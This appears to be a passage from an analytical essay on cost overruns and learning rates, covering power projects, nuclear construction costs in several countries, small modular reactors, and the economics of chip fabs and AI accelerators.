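Other researchers have found a similar ranking among power projects. The table compares average overruns from the modular natives study with two sets of figures from Sovacool's research. The last column comes from Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, which reports on a 2025 study by Sovacool and Hanee Ryu. Negative numbers mean projects came in under budget.

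| Technology | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Gilbert and colleagues | Sovacool and Ryu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 120% | 117% | 102.5% |
| Hydroelectric | 75% | 71% | 36.7% |
| Fossil-fuel or other thermal | 18% | 13% | 9.7% |
| Wind | 12% | 8% | not reported |
| Transmission | 8% | not reported | −3.6% |
| Solar | 1% | 1% | −2.2% |

Because the datasets agree, the ranking is unlikely to come from the way one team collected its data, though the datasets may share some projects. Large units don't always bring large overruns. Coal and gas plants are built in large units, but their average overruns are much closer to those of wind farms than to those of dams or reactors. Nuclear plants have exceptionally large overruns partly for reasons other than size, including changes in design and regulation during construction.

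Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* (2025) quotes Sovacool and Ryu's finding that the rate of cost escalation has declined since 1976. But it rose over time for nuclear and fossil-fuel plants and fell for solar.

Factors other than modularity may also explain differences in cost overruns. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, studied 401 electricity projects and concluded that financing, partnerships and accountability, along with modularity, may matter more than the technology itself. For instance, a solar developer spending its own money may have more reason to budget carefully than a government agency that can ask for more funding.

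Comparisons between regions can also mislead when their mix of projects differs. North America had the worst record on cost overruns of any region in the 2014 data, but Grist reports that it was in line with other regions or better once the researchers removed its many nuclear plants.

The same problem affects Sovacool and Ryu's results on project size. They analyzed 662 energy projects in 83 countries, which went over budget by about 40 percent on average. Together, the projects cost $1.358 trillion, about 67 percent more than their combined budgets of $812 billion. The total overrun can exceed the average only if projects with bigger budgets overran by larger percentages.

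Hurley, writing for Boston University, reports that the risk of cost overruns was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 MW, which Ryu takes as a reason to consider smaller, modular renewable projects. But large projects often use different technologies from small ones, so this threshold may largely separate dams and nuclear plants from everything else. In the 2014 data, hydroelectric projects averaged 1,865 MW and nuclear projects 987 MW, compared with 35 MW for wind and 39 MW for solar.

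Comparing larger and smaller projects of the same technology is a better test of modularity. A bigger solar farm usually has more panels, while a bigger dam is a larger single structure. If repeating small units makes costs predictable, overruns should increase with project size for dams but not for solar farms.

In a study of 350 power projects, Wilson and colleagues found that the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants, and to fall with size for solar and wind. They attribute the solar and wind result to the modular construction of standard units.

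Their sample is not independent of Sovacool's research, since they cite *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, by Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, as a data source. The two teams still disagree about two of the five technologies, nuclear and thermal plants. According to Grist's summary of the 2014 results, nuclear plants were prone to overruns at any size, and larger thermal plants had fewer overruns. The teams agree that bigger dams did worse and that bigger solar and wind farms did better.

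The result for solar and wind is the best evidence that a large project made of small units can stay close to its budget. However, most of these projects were small for power stations. Sovacool and colleagues describe capacities that often ranged from 1 to 250 MW, so the result may not hold for projects of a gigawatt or more, where the grid connection and other shared parts could be much harder to build.

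## Nuclear power: why costs rose with experience

Nuclear plants cost more than twice their budgets on average, and in several countries they also became more expensive as the industry gained experience, a pattern called negative learning. Costs rose about tenfold in the United States and roughly doubled in France, but they fell in South Korea and China, which also build large reactors. These national records don't fully support the common view that negative learning proves large, complex units can't get cheaper.

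These are overnight costs, adjusted for inflation. Overnight cost leaves out interest, as if the builders had finished the plant in a single night.

### Costs in the United States, France, Japan and South Korea

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) fitted an experience curve to 107 American plants and found a learning rate of −115 percent. Each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity multiplied the cost per kilowatt by about 2.15.

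Because an industry average could hide learning within particular designs, Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs of which American utilities had installed more than 8 GW each. Beyond that point, one set of international guidelines predicts savings of 6 percent per doubling. Costs rose for all four designs. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth. However, plants with the same reactor model still differed in other ways, so they weren't exact repeats.

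Unlike the United States, France had stable rules, a few standard designs, and a single state utility, EDF, that built every plant. Grubler (2010) nevertheless found in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that costs rose about 3.5-fold between the reactors of 1974 and those built after 1990. He took this as a warning against assuming that large, complex technologies will get cheaper with experience.

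Grubler had to estimate the cost of each reactor from EDF's annual investment spending. The French Court of Auditors published the actual figures in 2012, and *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that costs had grown by an average of 3.76 percent a year, compared with 8.97 percent on Grubler's estimates. Those estimates were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the last ones. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) added engineering costs to the audited figures and found that French costs rose by a factor of 2.4 between 1980 and 2000. American costs rose by a factor of 14 between Turkey Point 3 in 1972 and Shoreham in 1989.

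French costs rose mostly when EDF changed reactor designs. It built 34 reactors of 900 MW, 20 of 1,300 MW and four of 1,450 MW. Its next design brought a far larger increase. According to Enerdata's *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)*, the Court of Auditors estimated that the first French reactor of the new type could cost €19.1 billion, up from an original €3.3 billion. Even without its €4.2 billion of financing costs, the new estimate is 4.5 times the original figure.

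Much of the evidence for Japan and South Korea comes from a 2016 dataset by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The table gives figures from that dataset as Pielke reports them in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, along with his estimate for Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors begun and finished this century.

| Reactors | Overnight cost per kilowatt (2010 dollars) |
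|---|---|
| United States, 1960s | about $1,000 |
| United States, completed after 1979 | up to nearly $11,000 |
| United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 | $7,730 |
| Japan, two early imported designs | $6,500 and $12,400 |
| Japan, begun through the late 1970s | $1,300 to $2,400 |
| Japan, begun from the 1980s to 2004 | $2,200 to $5,700 |
| South Korea, first commercial reactor, begun 1972 | $3,500 |
| South Korea, begun 1997 | $1,690 |
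| South Korea, begun 2008 to 2013 | $1,762 to $2,061 |

South Korea is an important counterexample to the idea that nuclear costs inherently rise with experience. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, calls that idea an extraordinary claim. Korean costs fell by about 40 percent between the first reactor, an imported American design, and the most recent ones, but they rose slightly after 1997, so the trend depends on where the series begins. In Japan, costs fell if the series includes the early imports, one of which produced only 10 MW, but rose if it starts with the commercial reactors of the 1970s.

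The Asian data are also less reliable. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea, citing Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues' reply to the 2016 dataset. Construction times are easier to check, and they have stayed fairly short in all three countries.

### China's large reactors

China has built more reactors than any other country in the past two decades. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that the country's reactor construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

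In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a seminar at Harvard, Liu said he collected total investment costs from news reports, yearbooks, environmental filings and interviews, then removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5 percent. He tried to use final costs, which can differ greatly from planned ones. The Taishan plant cost 70 percent more than its initial estimate. No outside auditor has checked the figures, but only large errors could hide an increase like the American one.

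Liu and colleagues credit the decline mainly to Chinese suppliers. China began by importing reactors, then made the simpler parts itself and later the safety-critical ones. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imports, and plants with a larger share of domestic content cost less. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of local supply, because domestic content grew along with experience, and some plants with a lot of foreign equipment were also the first of a new design.

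Liu found little sign that repetition itself lowered costs. China built most of its fleet to two domestic designs. One showed no statistically significant learning. The other got cheaper, but its builders were also switching to local suppliers and putting more reactors on each site. Construction firms got faster at building the structures as they gained experience. Installation firms got slower, which Liu attributes to equipment that varied between designs and grew more complicated. The second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first.

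Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim that nuclear power has generally had negative learning "even in China". They give no Chinese cost series and cite only a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner. If the claim is about cost, Liu's data contradict it, because costs halved and then leveled off instead of rising. The first reactors of the safer designs that China adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident did cost more, so a series that started in the late 2000s and ended with them would show costs rising. The data do support the weaker claim that even China has had trouble making reactors cheaper through repetition.

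China's costs also depend on local conditions. Liu reports that China's newest domestic design costs about $2 per watt at home and about twice as much in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported reactors.

### Reactor size

Engineers made reactors larger to save money per kilowatt, but most of the American studies that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque review found that larger ones cost more per kilowatt. One explanation is that larger reactors were harder to manage and attracted stricter scrutiny, so they took longer to build.

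The French data don't separate the effect of size from that of experience, because EDF moved to larger reactors as it built more of them. The correlation between size and the number of reactors already completed was 0.87. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque dealt with this by combining correlated variables into a few underlying trends. They found that neither larger size nor total experience lowered costs, but that experience with the same type of reactor did.

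China is a weak test of whether reactor size affects cost. Liu found no clear relationship between the two there, but most Chinese reactors are close to 1,000 MW, so their sizes vary little. Still, China and Korea have both built large reactors for decades without a sustained rise in cost.

In *Right-Sizing Reactors*, a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Lovering (2025) writes that in her analysis of eight countries, those with the greatest savings from larger reactors also had the greatest cost escalation. A larger reactor may therefore be cheaper than a smaller one built under the same conditions, while the effort to build ever larger reactors makes those conditions worse.

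### Varied designs and builders

American utilities ordered reactors from four main vendors and hired many different engineering firms. As a result, much of what builders learned on one project was of little use on the next. To measure the effect, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel grouped earlier plants by whether they shared each French or American reactor's design, its architect-engineer (the firm that supervises construction and coordinates the contractors), both or neither. Only experience with plants that shared both significantly lowered costs.

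They also measured how varied the reactors under construction in each country were at any one time. Their index adds up the squares of the designs' shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²

The index is 1 if every reactor has the same design and 0.25 if four designs have equal shares. Reactors took less time to build when the index was high, and shorter construction lowered their cost. Because utilities may also pay more to finish sooner, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used expected growth in electricity demand to isolate the effect of construction time on cost. This works only if expected demand affects how urgently a utility wants a plant and does not otherwise affect its cost.

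Countries with a larger stock of nuclear patents had higher construction costs, probably because most nuclear innovation aims to improve safety.

These results are compatible with Eash-Gates and colleagues' finding that costs rose within each standard American design, because a regression estimates what learning saved with other influences held constant, while the recorded costs reflect all influences together. Learning may have made the tenth plant cheaper than it would otherwise have been, even though new rules and falling productivity made it more expensive than the first. The four American designs also had many different builders.

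Even when builders learned, plant owners didn't always benefit. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, cite a federal study that found significant learning only where the owner managed construction itself. Those plants also cost 35 percent less. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque mention two possible reasons why owners didn't benefit: experienced contractors could charge more and keep the savings, or contracts that reimbursed all their costs gave them little reason to save.

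### Regulation and indirect costs

There is good evidence that regulation raised American costs. Pielke reports that the number of federal guides on acceptable design and construction practices grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor partly melted down, added to costs and delays. In the 2016 dataset, reactors under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. But this comparison doesn't separate the accident's effect from other changes over those years, and American costs were already rising before the accident.

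Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a plant with one type of Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs caused 72 percent of the cost increase between those years. These "soft" costs include engineering, purchasing, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Direct costs cover the materials, equipment and labor for the physical plant.

Pielke presents the 72 percent as evidence for the effect of regulation. Regulation surely caused some of it, but "indirect" describes what the owner paid for, not why. If a project runs a year late, the supervisors' extra salaries count as indirect whether the delay came from a new safety rule, a late pump or an unfinished drawing. The federal database behind these figures lists the growth of rules and the owners' reactions to them as causes, along with rework, designs that reached the site too late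 and low morale. These causes overlap, since a new rule can make a drawing late, so it would be equally wrong to blame bad management for all the rest.

Plants built under the same national rules also differed greatly in cost. Forsyth and colleagues compared two cost models from that database, both for a 1,144 MW plant entering service in 1987. In the model based on typical American experience, the plant cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build, while in the one based on the better-run projects, it cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months.

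Including interest, the cost gap between the two plants is $1.31 billion. In Forsyth and colleagues' model, design and management account for 41 percent of it, construction subcontractors for 26 percent, the regulator for 22 percent and equipment suppliers for 11 percent. These shares depend on assumptions, including that the regulator is responsible for all rework caused by incomplete designs. If the subcontractors were somewhat less competent than the model assumes, their share would rise to 38 percent. The comparison also leaves out any costs that regulation added to both plants.

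Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The design didn't change before 1987, and cost rose mainly because workers installed steel and concrete more slowly. Westinghouse then introduced the AP1000, the design used at Vogtle, which relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling. Air had to pass between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so the two could no longer support each other, and the steel became five times as thick.

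They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety requirements and inspections that interfered with construction, another 30 percent or so to research and development, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. The safety share is probably too low, because they count the AP1000's thicker shell under research and development even though safety was one of its purposes. These shares may not hold for the whole plant, since the direct cost of containment was only 3 to 4 percent of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987.

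### Productivity and supply chains

Crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project abandoned in 2017, installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to 13 times more slowly. Productivity fell across American construction, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that it fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction. Interviews with workers suggest that management was a large part of the problem. Craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had schedules that clashed with other crews'.

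Prefabrication did not solve this problem. Factories made large steel modules for the AP1000 to save work on site, but crews still had to assemble and weld the modules, install pipes and cables, and carry out extra quality checks. The average rate of steel installation was no better than in earlier decades.

At Vogtle, American builders were also starting again after a 30-year break. According to a government review that Pielke cites, some components failed 40 to 80 percent of their tests, modules arrived late or incomplete, and the workforce lacked experience. The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, so some learning was still possible.

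Large units make these gaps more likely, because a country that needs only a few reactors may order several at once and then none for decades. China avoided this by approving new reactors regularly, including about ten a year since 2022.

### Interest and delay

Overnight cost excludes interest, so interest can't explain the rise in overnight cost, but it made the rise in total cost much larger. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion in total if begun in the mid-1960s and $2.9 billion if begun a decade later.

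Delay and high interest rates compound each other. If a builder spends the same amount at the end of each year for T years, at an interest rate r, then

total cost / overnight cost = ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (r · T)

Interest adds about 9 percent to the overnight cost of a typical Chinese plant, which is financed at 3.5 percent and takes six years to build. It adds 78 percent when a plant is financed at 10 percent and takes 12 years.

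Delay raises overnight cost too, because the owner keeps paying for supervisors, rented equipment and idle crews. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that construction time was one of the main drivers of overnight cost. A late solar farm also costs money, but its owner can often connect the finished sections while the rest are being built, which isn't possible with a reactor.

### Small modular reactors

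Developers of small modular reactors hope to avoid these problems by making units of 300 MW or less, largely in factories. The savings from building many identical units would then have to make up for the lost savings from size. Lovering reports that engineers often assume a reactor's total cost grows as its capacity to the power 0.6, the average exponent from 28 studies of American reactors completed before Three Mile Island. On that assumption, a 300 MW reactor would initially cost 62 percent more per kilowatt than a 1,000 MW reactor, and a 5 MW microreactor more than eight times as much. The table shows how many units a manufacturer would have to build before the latest one matched the large reactor's cost per kilowatt, assuming the large reactor got no cheaper.

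| Learning rate | 300 MW reactor | 5 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about the 670th unit | trillions of units |
| 10% | 24th unit | about the millionth unit |
| 15% | 8th unit | about the 8,400th unit |
| 20% | 5th unit | about the 720th unit |

Lovering says that in models, small reactors become cheaper than large ones within the first dozen units. For a 300 MW reactor under the assumptions above, this would require a learning rate of about 13 percent. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that published projections of learning rates for reactors range from 1 to 10 percent, with small modular reactors at the upper end. A dozen units is therefore optimistic, but it is possible because a simpler design could reduce the initial cost disadvantage and a shorter construction period would save interest.

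A nuclear plant's vulnerability to construction delays may depend more on the amount of work done on site than on the size of its reactors. Lovering describes modeling by Stewart and Shirvan that compared four designs. The most vulnerable was a plant with several small reactors in a shared cooling pool, because the pool still required a lot of work on site. A plant with a single 290 MW reactor needed the least on-site labor and was the least vulnerable.

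The case for small reactors still relies on models because, as Lovering notes, no factory has yet mass-produced reactors. The price of the first one will show how much cost advantage is lost by making a reactor small. To learn how fast later units get cheaper, researchers will need the final costs of perhaps ten or more units of one design. Manufacturers also need enough orders to justify building a factory, but they can't offer the prices that would attract those orders until they have built it.

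### How much unit size explains

Unit size can't be the main reason that American costs rose, because China also relied on large reactors and its costs halved while American costs increased about tenfold. Rules that changed during construction, a mixture of designs and builders, poor site management and the loss of suppliers explain the American record better, although nobody has reliably measured how much each contributed.

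Large units help explain why no country has cut nuclear costs as steadily as manufacturers have cut the cost of solar panels. Even a country committed to nuclear power builds few copies of a reactor. EDF built about 18 of its most repeated type, which is just over four doublings from the first. At a learning rate of 5 percent per doubling, costs would fall by about a fifth, and one design change could cancel the savings.

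Large reactors also take longer to build, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Regulators can easily change the rules during the eight or ten years it takes to build a reactor, whereas a solar panel is made too quickly for that to happen. Much of the work has to happen on site, where American productivity was worst, and a delay in one part can hold up the whole plant.

South Korea and China avoided most of these problems by standardizing designs, ordering reactors regularly and keeping rules stable. The nuclear record is therefore stronger evidence that lumpy technologies will get cheaper slowly than that they will get more expensive.

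## Computer chips: fast improvement from very large factories

A fab, the factory that makes computer chips, can cost as much as a nuclear plant, and only a few companies can afford to build one for the most advanced chips. Yet chips have improved faster than almost any other product. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which multiplies it by about 34 million over 50 years. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) write in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that the law has held up remarkably well for over 50 years.

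The unit here is the chip, because that is what buyers install, so chips fit the theory that small units improve quickly. But making even one advanced chip requires a very large fabrication plant, or fab, which complicates the theory. Large solar factories raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Chips might improve quickly because of repetition inside the fab, its standard tools, the physics of shrinking transistors or the size of the market, and these explanations have different implications for other technologies.

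### What a leading fab costs

A fab prints circuits layer by layer onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, which workers test and cut apart.

Around 1970 a fab cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to an essay on SemiWiki. A leading fab now costs $10 billion to $20 billion, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), and Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is projected to cost $25 billion, according to SemiWiki. Rock's law, which Intel co-founder Gordon Moore attributed to Intel board member Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025). By the figures above, the cost has doubled about every four and a half years, or about every six after inflation.

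Part of the increase comes from equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 48 EUV systems that year, and ChipPub puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion, an average of about €240 million each. ASML's revenue from its newest type, called High-NA, rose by €0.7 billion when sales rose from two machines to four. That implies about €350 million per machine, close to the $400 million that DIGITIMES reports.

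The biggest spender is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. TSMC (2026) reports capital spending of $40.9 billion in 2025. The company has since raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*).

### How volume dilutes the cost of a fab

An example with invented figures shows how a $20 billion factory can make a $19 chip. The owner spreads the cost of the fab evenly over five years, so depreciation is $4 billion a year whether or not the fab makes anything. At full capacity the fab processes 600,000 wafers a year, and each wafer needs another $4,000 of materials, labor and energy. A wafer holds 640 small chips of 100 square millimeters, of which 90 percent work, or 64 large chips of 800 square millimeters, of which 45 percent work. The share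 that works is the yield. The cost of a working chip is

(annual depreciation / wafers a year + other costs per wafer) / (chips per wafer × yield)

| Wafers a year | Depreciation per wafer | Cost of a small chip | Cost of a large chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | $6,667 | $19 | $370 |
| 300,000 | $13,333 | $30 | $602 |
| 60,000 | $66,667 | $123 | $2,454 |
| 6,000 | $666,667 | $1,164 | $23,287 |

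At full capacity the fab makes about 346 million working small chips a year, and its construction adds less than $12 to the cost of each. After five years the construction cost is fully depreciated, and a small chip costs $7.

TSMC's accounts show both effects. The company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which TSMC (2026) attributes partly to fuller use of its fabs. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* links the company's hopes for higher margins to its 3-nanometer fabs, which it will finish depreciating in late 2026.

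High volume explains why chips can be cheap, but not why they keep improving, since a reactor also spreads its cost over billions of kilowatt-hours. Chips differ because each new fab puts many more transistors on a wafer. If Rock's law and Moore's law both hold, the cost of a fab doubles in four years, while the number of transistors on a wafer quadruples. If the new fab processes the same number of wafers, the cost of a wafer rises by 62.5 percent to $17,333, but the cost per transistor falls by 59 percent. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) also argues that cost per transistor fell while fabs grew more expensive.

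### Repetition inside the fab

A company may build only a few fabs, but each one repeats the same steps on hundreds of thousands of wafers a year. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) is the best-known measurement of what chipmakers learn from this repetition. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly sales from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992 for successive generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Firms didn't disclose their production costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares.

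They found an average learning rate of 20 percent. Much of this learning raises the yield, which is the share of chips that work. When a chip first goes into production, as many as 90 percent of the copies can be defective, but that share later falls below 10 percent. Raising the yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth, about as much as ten doublings of output would at a 20 percent learning rate.

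Goldberg and colleagues estimate a similar rate, about 22 percent, for foundries. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip buyers between 2004 and 2019. Both estimates are close to the 20.5 percent average that Dahlgren found for small technologies, so chips do not seem to improve unusually fast with each doubling of output. They improve fast per year largely because output doubles so often.

Like other learning rates, these estimates depend on what else the model accounts for. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average was still 18 percent, but the rates for individual generations ranged from 1 to 32 percent. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning in DRAM after accounting for firms that make several products at once.

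It is less clear whether learning carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM meaningfully lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases. If that pattern is typical, learning makes a chip cheaper during its three to five years on the market, but the maker of the next chip starts almost from scratch. However, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning did carry over between generations of another kind of memory chip, and Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries apply what they learn from one process to others. On the reading least favorable to learning, repetition explains the cost decline within each generation but not between generations.

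Repetition can also help with very large machines. Bits&Chips reports that only ten High-NA machines were running in mid-2026, but they had already exposed more than 1.35 million wafers. ASML expects to use the data to find faults and raise the machines' availability to 90 percent by the end of the year. Measuring experience by the number of machines sold would badly understate how much practice their operators have had.

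If repetition is the main explanation, other technologies should improve quickly when their makers can repeat a short step many times and soon see whether it worked, however large the factory is. Solar cells and batteries fit this description. Applying the unit-size theory to the process step instead of the finished product reconciles it with large chip factories, but also makes it harder to test, because nearly every large object contains something small and repeated, including the thousands of welds in a reactor. American builders presumably learned less from those welds because crews made them under changing conditions and from changing drawings, whereas a fab keeps conditions as constant as it can.

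Chip factories need more than constant conditions to improve. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that learning comes from deliberate efforts to raise yield and cut costs, and isn't just a byproduct of volume.

### Fabs as copied sets of tools

Much of a fab consists of standard machines that suppliers sell to several chipmakers. The fab needs a complete set, since a wafer can't skip a step, but its owner can then add capacity by buying more of the same machines. Owners also copy whole processes between sites, as Intel does under its "Copy Exactly" policy of matching equipment and settings across fabs. In 1982, IBM engineers quoted by Irwin and Klenow described a similar exchange between plants in Vermont and Germany that made the same memory chip. The plants regularly compared defects, and any breakthrough in yield at one quickly reached the other.

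Standard tools also let a company change one step at a time. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, Intel has qualified High-NA machines for only some layers of its 18A chips. It prints the rest with existing equipment. A High-NA machine is extremely expensive, but running one more trial on it is not, and DIGITIMES reports that Intel ran about 300,000 trial wafers through two of the machines before qualifying them.

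Copies are imperfect, however. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers develop a process and is lost when they move the process. TSMC reports that its overseas fabs reduce its gross margin.

If this explanation is right, a large facility made of standard equipment in a repeated layout will be easier to expand and probably easier to build on schedule. It won't necessarily get cheaper, and fabs haven't. Even the tools have become more expensive, because their makers use what they learn mainly to improve performance. The correlation between the throughput of EUV machines and their average price is very strong, according to a description quoted by Tom's Hardware. Buyers pay more per machine but get more wafers from it. Modular construction may therefore help a company build the same fab again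 without being the reason its chips improve.

### The physics of smaller transistors

When engineers shrink a transistor, it becomes cheaper, faster and more efficient. Most products don't improve in this way when they are made smaller. Goldberg and colleagues note that making the lines on a chip 30 percent narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in the same area, because each one takes up about half the space (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

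The gains in speed and energy follow from a rule called Dennard scaling, after the engineer Robert Dennard. Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and its voltage to 70 percent of their former values:

1. Its capacitance, the charge it must hold per volt, also falls to 70 percent, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often.
2. The energy for each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34 percent.
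3. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so it falls to 0.34 × 1.4, or about 49 percent.

Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half as much power, so the chip does far more work without getting hotter.

A solar panel of half the size collects half as much light, and a smaller reactor usually costs more per kilowatt. On this explanation, fast improvement should be limited to products that handle information, such as disk drives, because a bit can take up less space and still hold the same information, while a kilowatt-hour or a ton of cement can't shrink in the same way.

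Scaling made progress easier, but it can't account for all of it. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 2000s, and chips have kept improving since. The article also reports that energy efficiency improved at a similar rate in earlier technologies, such as vacuum tubes. If scaling were the whole explanation, it would replace the unit-size theory, because the important size would be that of the smallest feature inside the product, and the product itself could even grow.

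Progress has become harder without it. The Wikipedia article cites chip designers who say the industry has fallen behind Moore's law since about 2010. *State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025), a blog post that gives no source for its figures, claims that doubling now takes three or four years and that cost per transistor has fallen more slowly since the 5-nanometer generation. Slower doubling could plausibly explain the slower fall in cost. In the invented example, if the number of transistors only doubles in the four years it takes the cost of a fab to double, cost per transistor falls by 19 percent instead of 59.

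### Demand that pays for the next fab

A company can afford a more expensive fab only if it expects to sell more chips. Irwin and Klenow cite estimates that chip sales rise by 1.5 to 2.3 percent when the price falls by 1 percent. At their middle value of 1.8, halving the price multiplies the number of chips sold by about 3.5, so buyers spend 74 percent more in total. Cheaper chips thus bring in the money for the next generation. If sales rose by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent price cut, price cuts would reduce the industry's revenue.

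The industry needs this growth to pay for new fabs. TechSoda reports that TSMC has kept capital spending at around 30 percent of its revenue for three years. If the cost of a fab doubles every four years, a company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on fabs must increase its revenue by 19 percent a year to keep building the same number.

Foundries helped by pooling orders from many companies that design chips but own no fab. Such companies make up about 90 percent of all semiconductor firms, according to Goldberg and colleagues. A phone maker and a car maker can share a fab that neither could fill alone.

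If this explanation is right, products from large factories will improve quickly as long as lower prices keep bringing in new buyers, and more slowly once the market is full. Demand alone is not enough, because the French state utility ordered 58 reactors and their costs still rose. But the explanation supports the unit-size theory, since small, cheap units can reach many more buyers than large ones.

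Together, repetition and demand make a reasonable case that small units helped chips improve. But scaling also gave chipmakers a large advantage unrelated to how many units they sold, so the chip record may not apply to other technologies. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from each.

### The price-performance of AI accelerators

Accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, have become more expensive but provide much more computing performance per dollar. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, compared the computing performance of all accelerators sold each quarter with the money spent on them. Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

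The rate of improvement over a longer period is similar. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, or an improvement of roughly 49 percent a year over nine years.

Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the price of Nvidia's older H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised that chip's performance per dollar by only about 8 percent a year after inflation. Epoch AI holds the prices of the other chips constant, so it may miss some discounts, but most of the improvement clearly came from replacing one design with another.

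Epoch AI's data also allow a rough estimate of the learning rate. Quarterly spending rose from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion over the period, and performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so the amount of performance sold per quarter rose about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. If cumulative sales grew as fast, the price of performance fell by about 16 percent per doubling. Including chips sold before 2023 would reduce the number of doublings and so raise the rate somewhat. With or without those chips, the improvement per doubling looks ordinary, and accelerators improve exceptionally fast per year because their cumulative sales double so often. If experience drives the improvement, slower sales growth should also slow the gains in performance per dollar.

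Epoch AI's figures are based on prices, not production costs. Nvidia's high margins make up part of the price, so a change in those margins could raise or lower price-performance even if the chips stayed the same. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look better than they otherwise would. The figures also assume peak performance, which real workloads may not reach.

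### Chiplets

Chipmakers have also begun to combine small chips, called chiplets, in one package so that they work as a single larger chip. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, join two large pieces of silicon.

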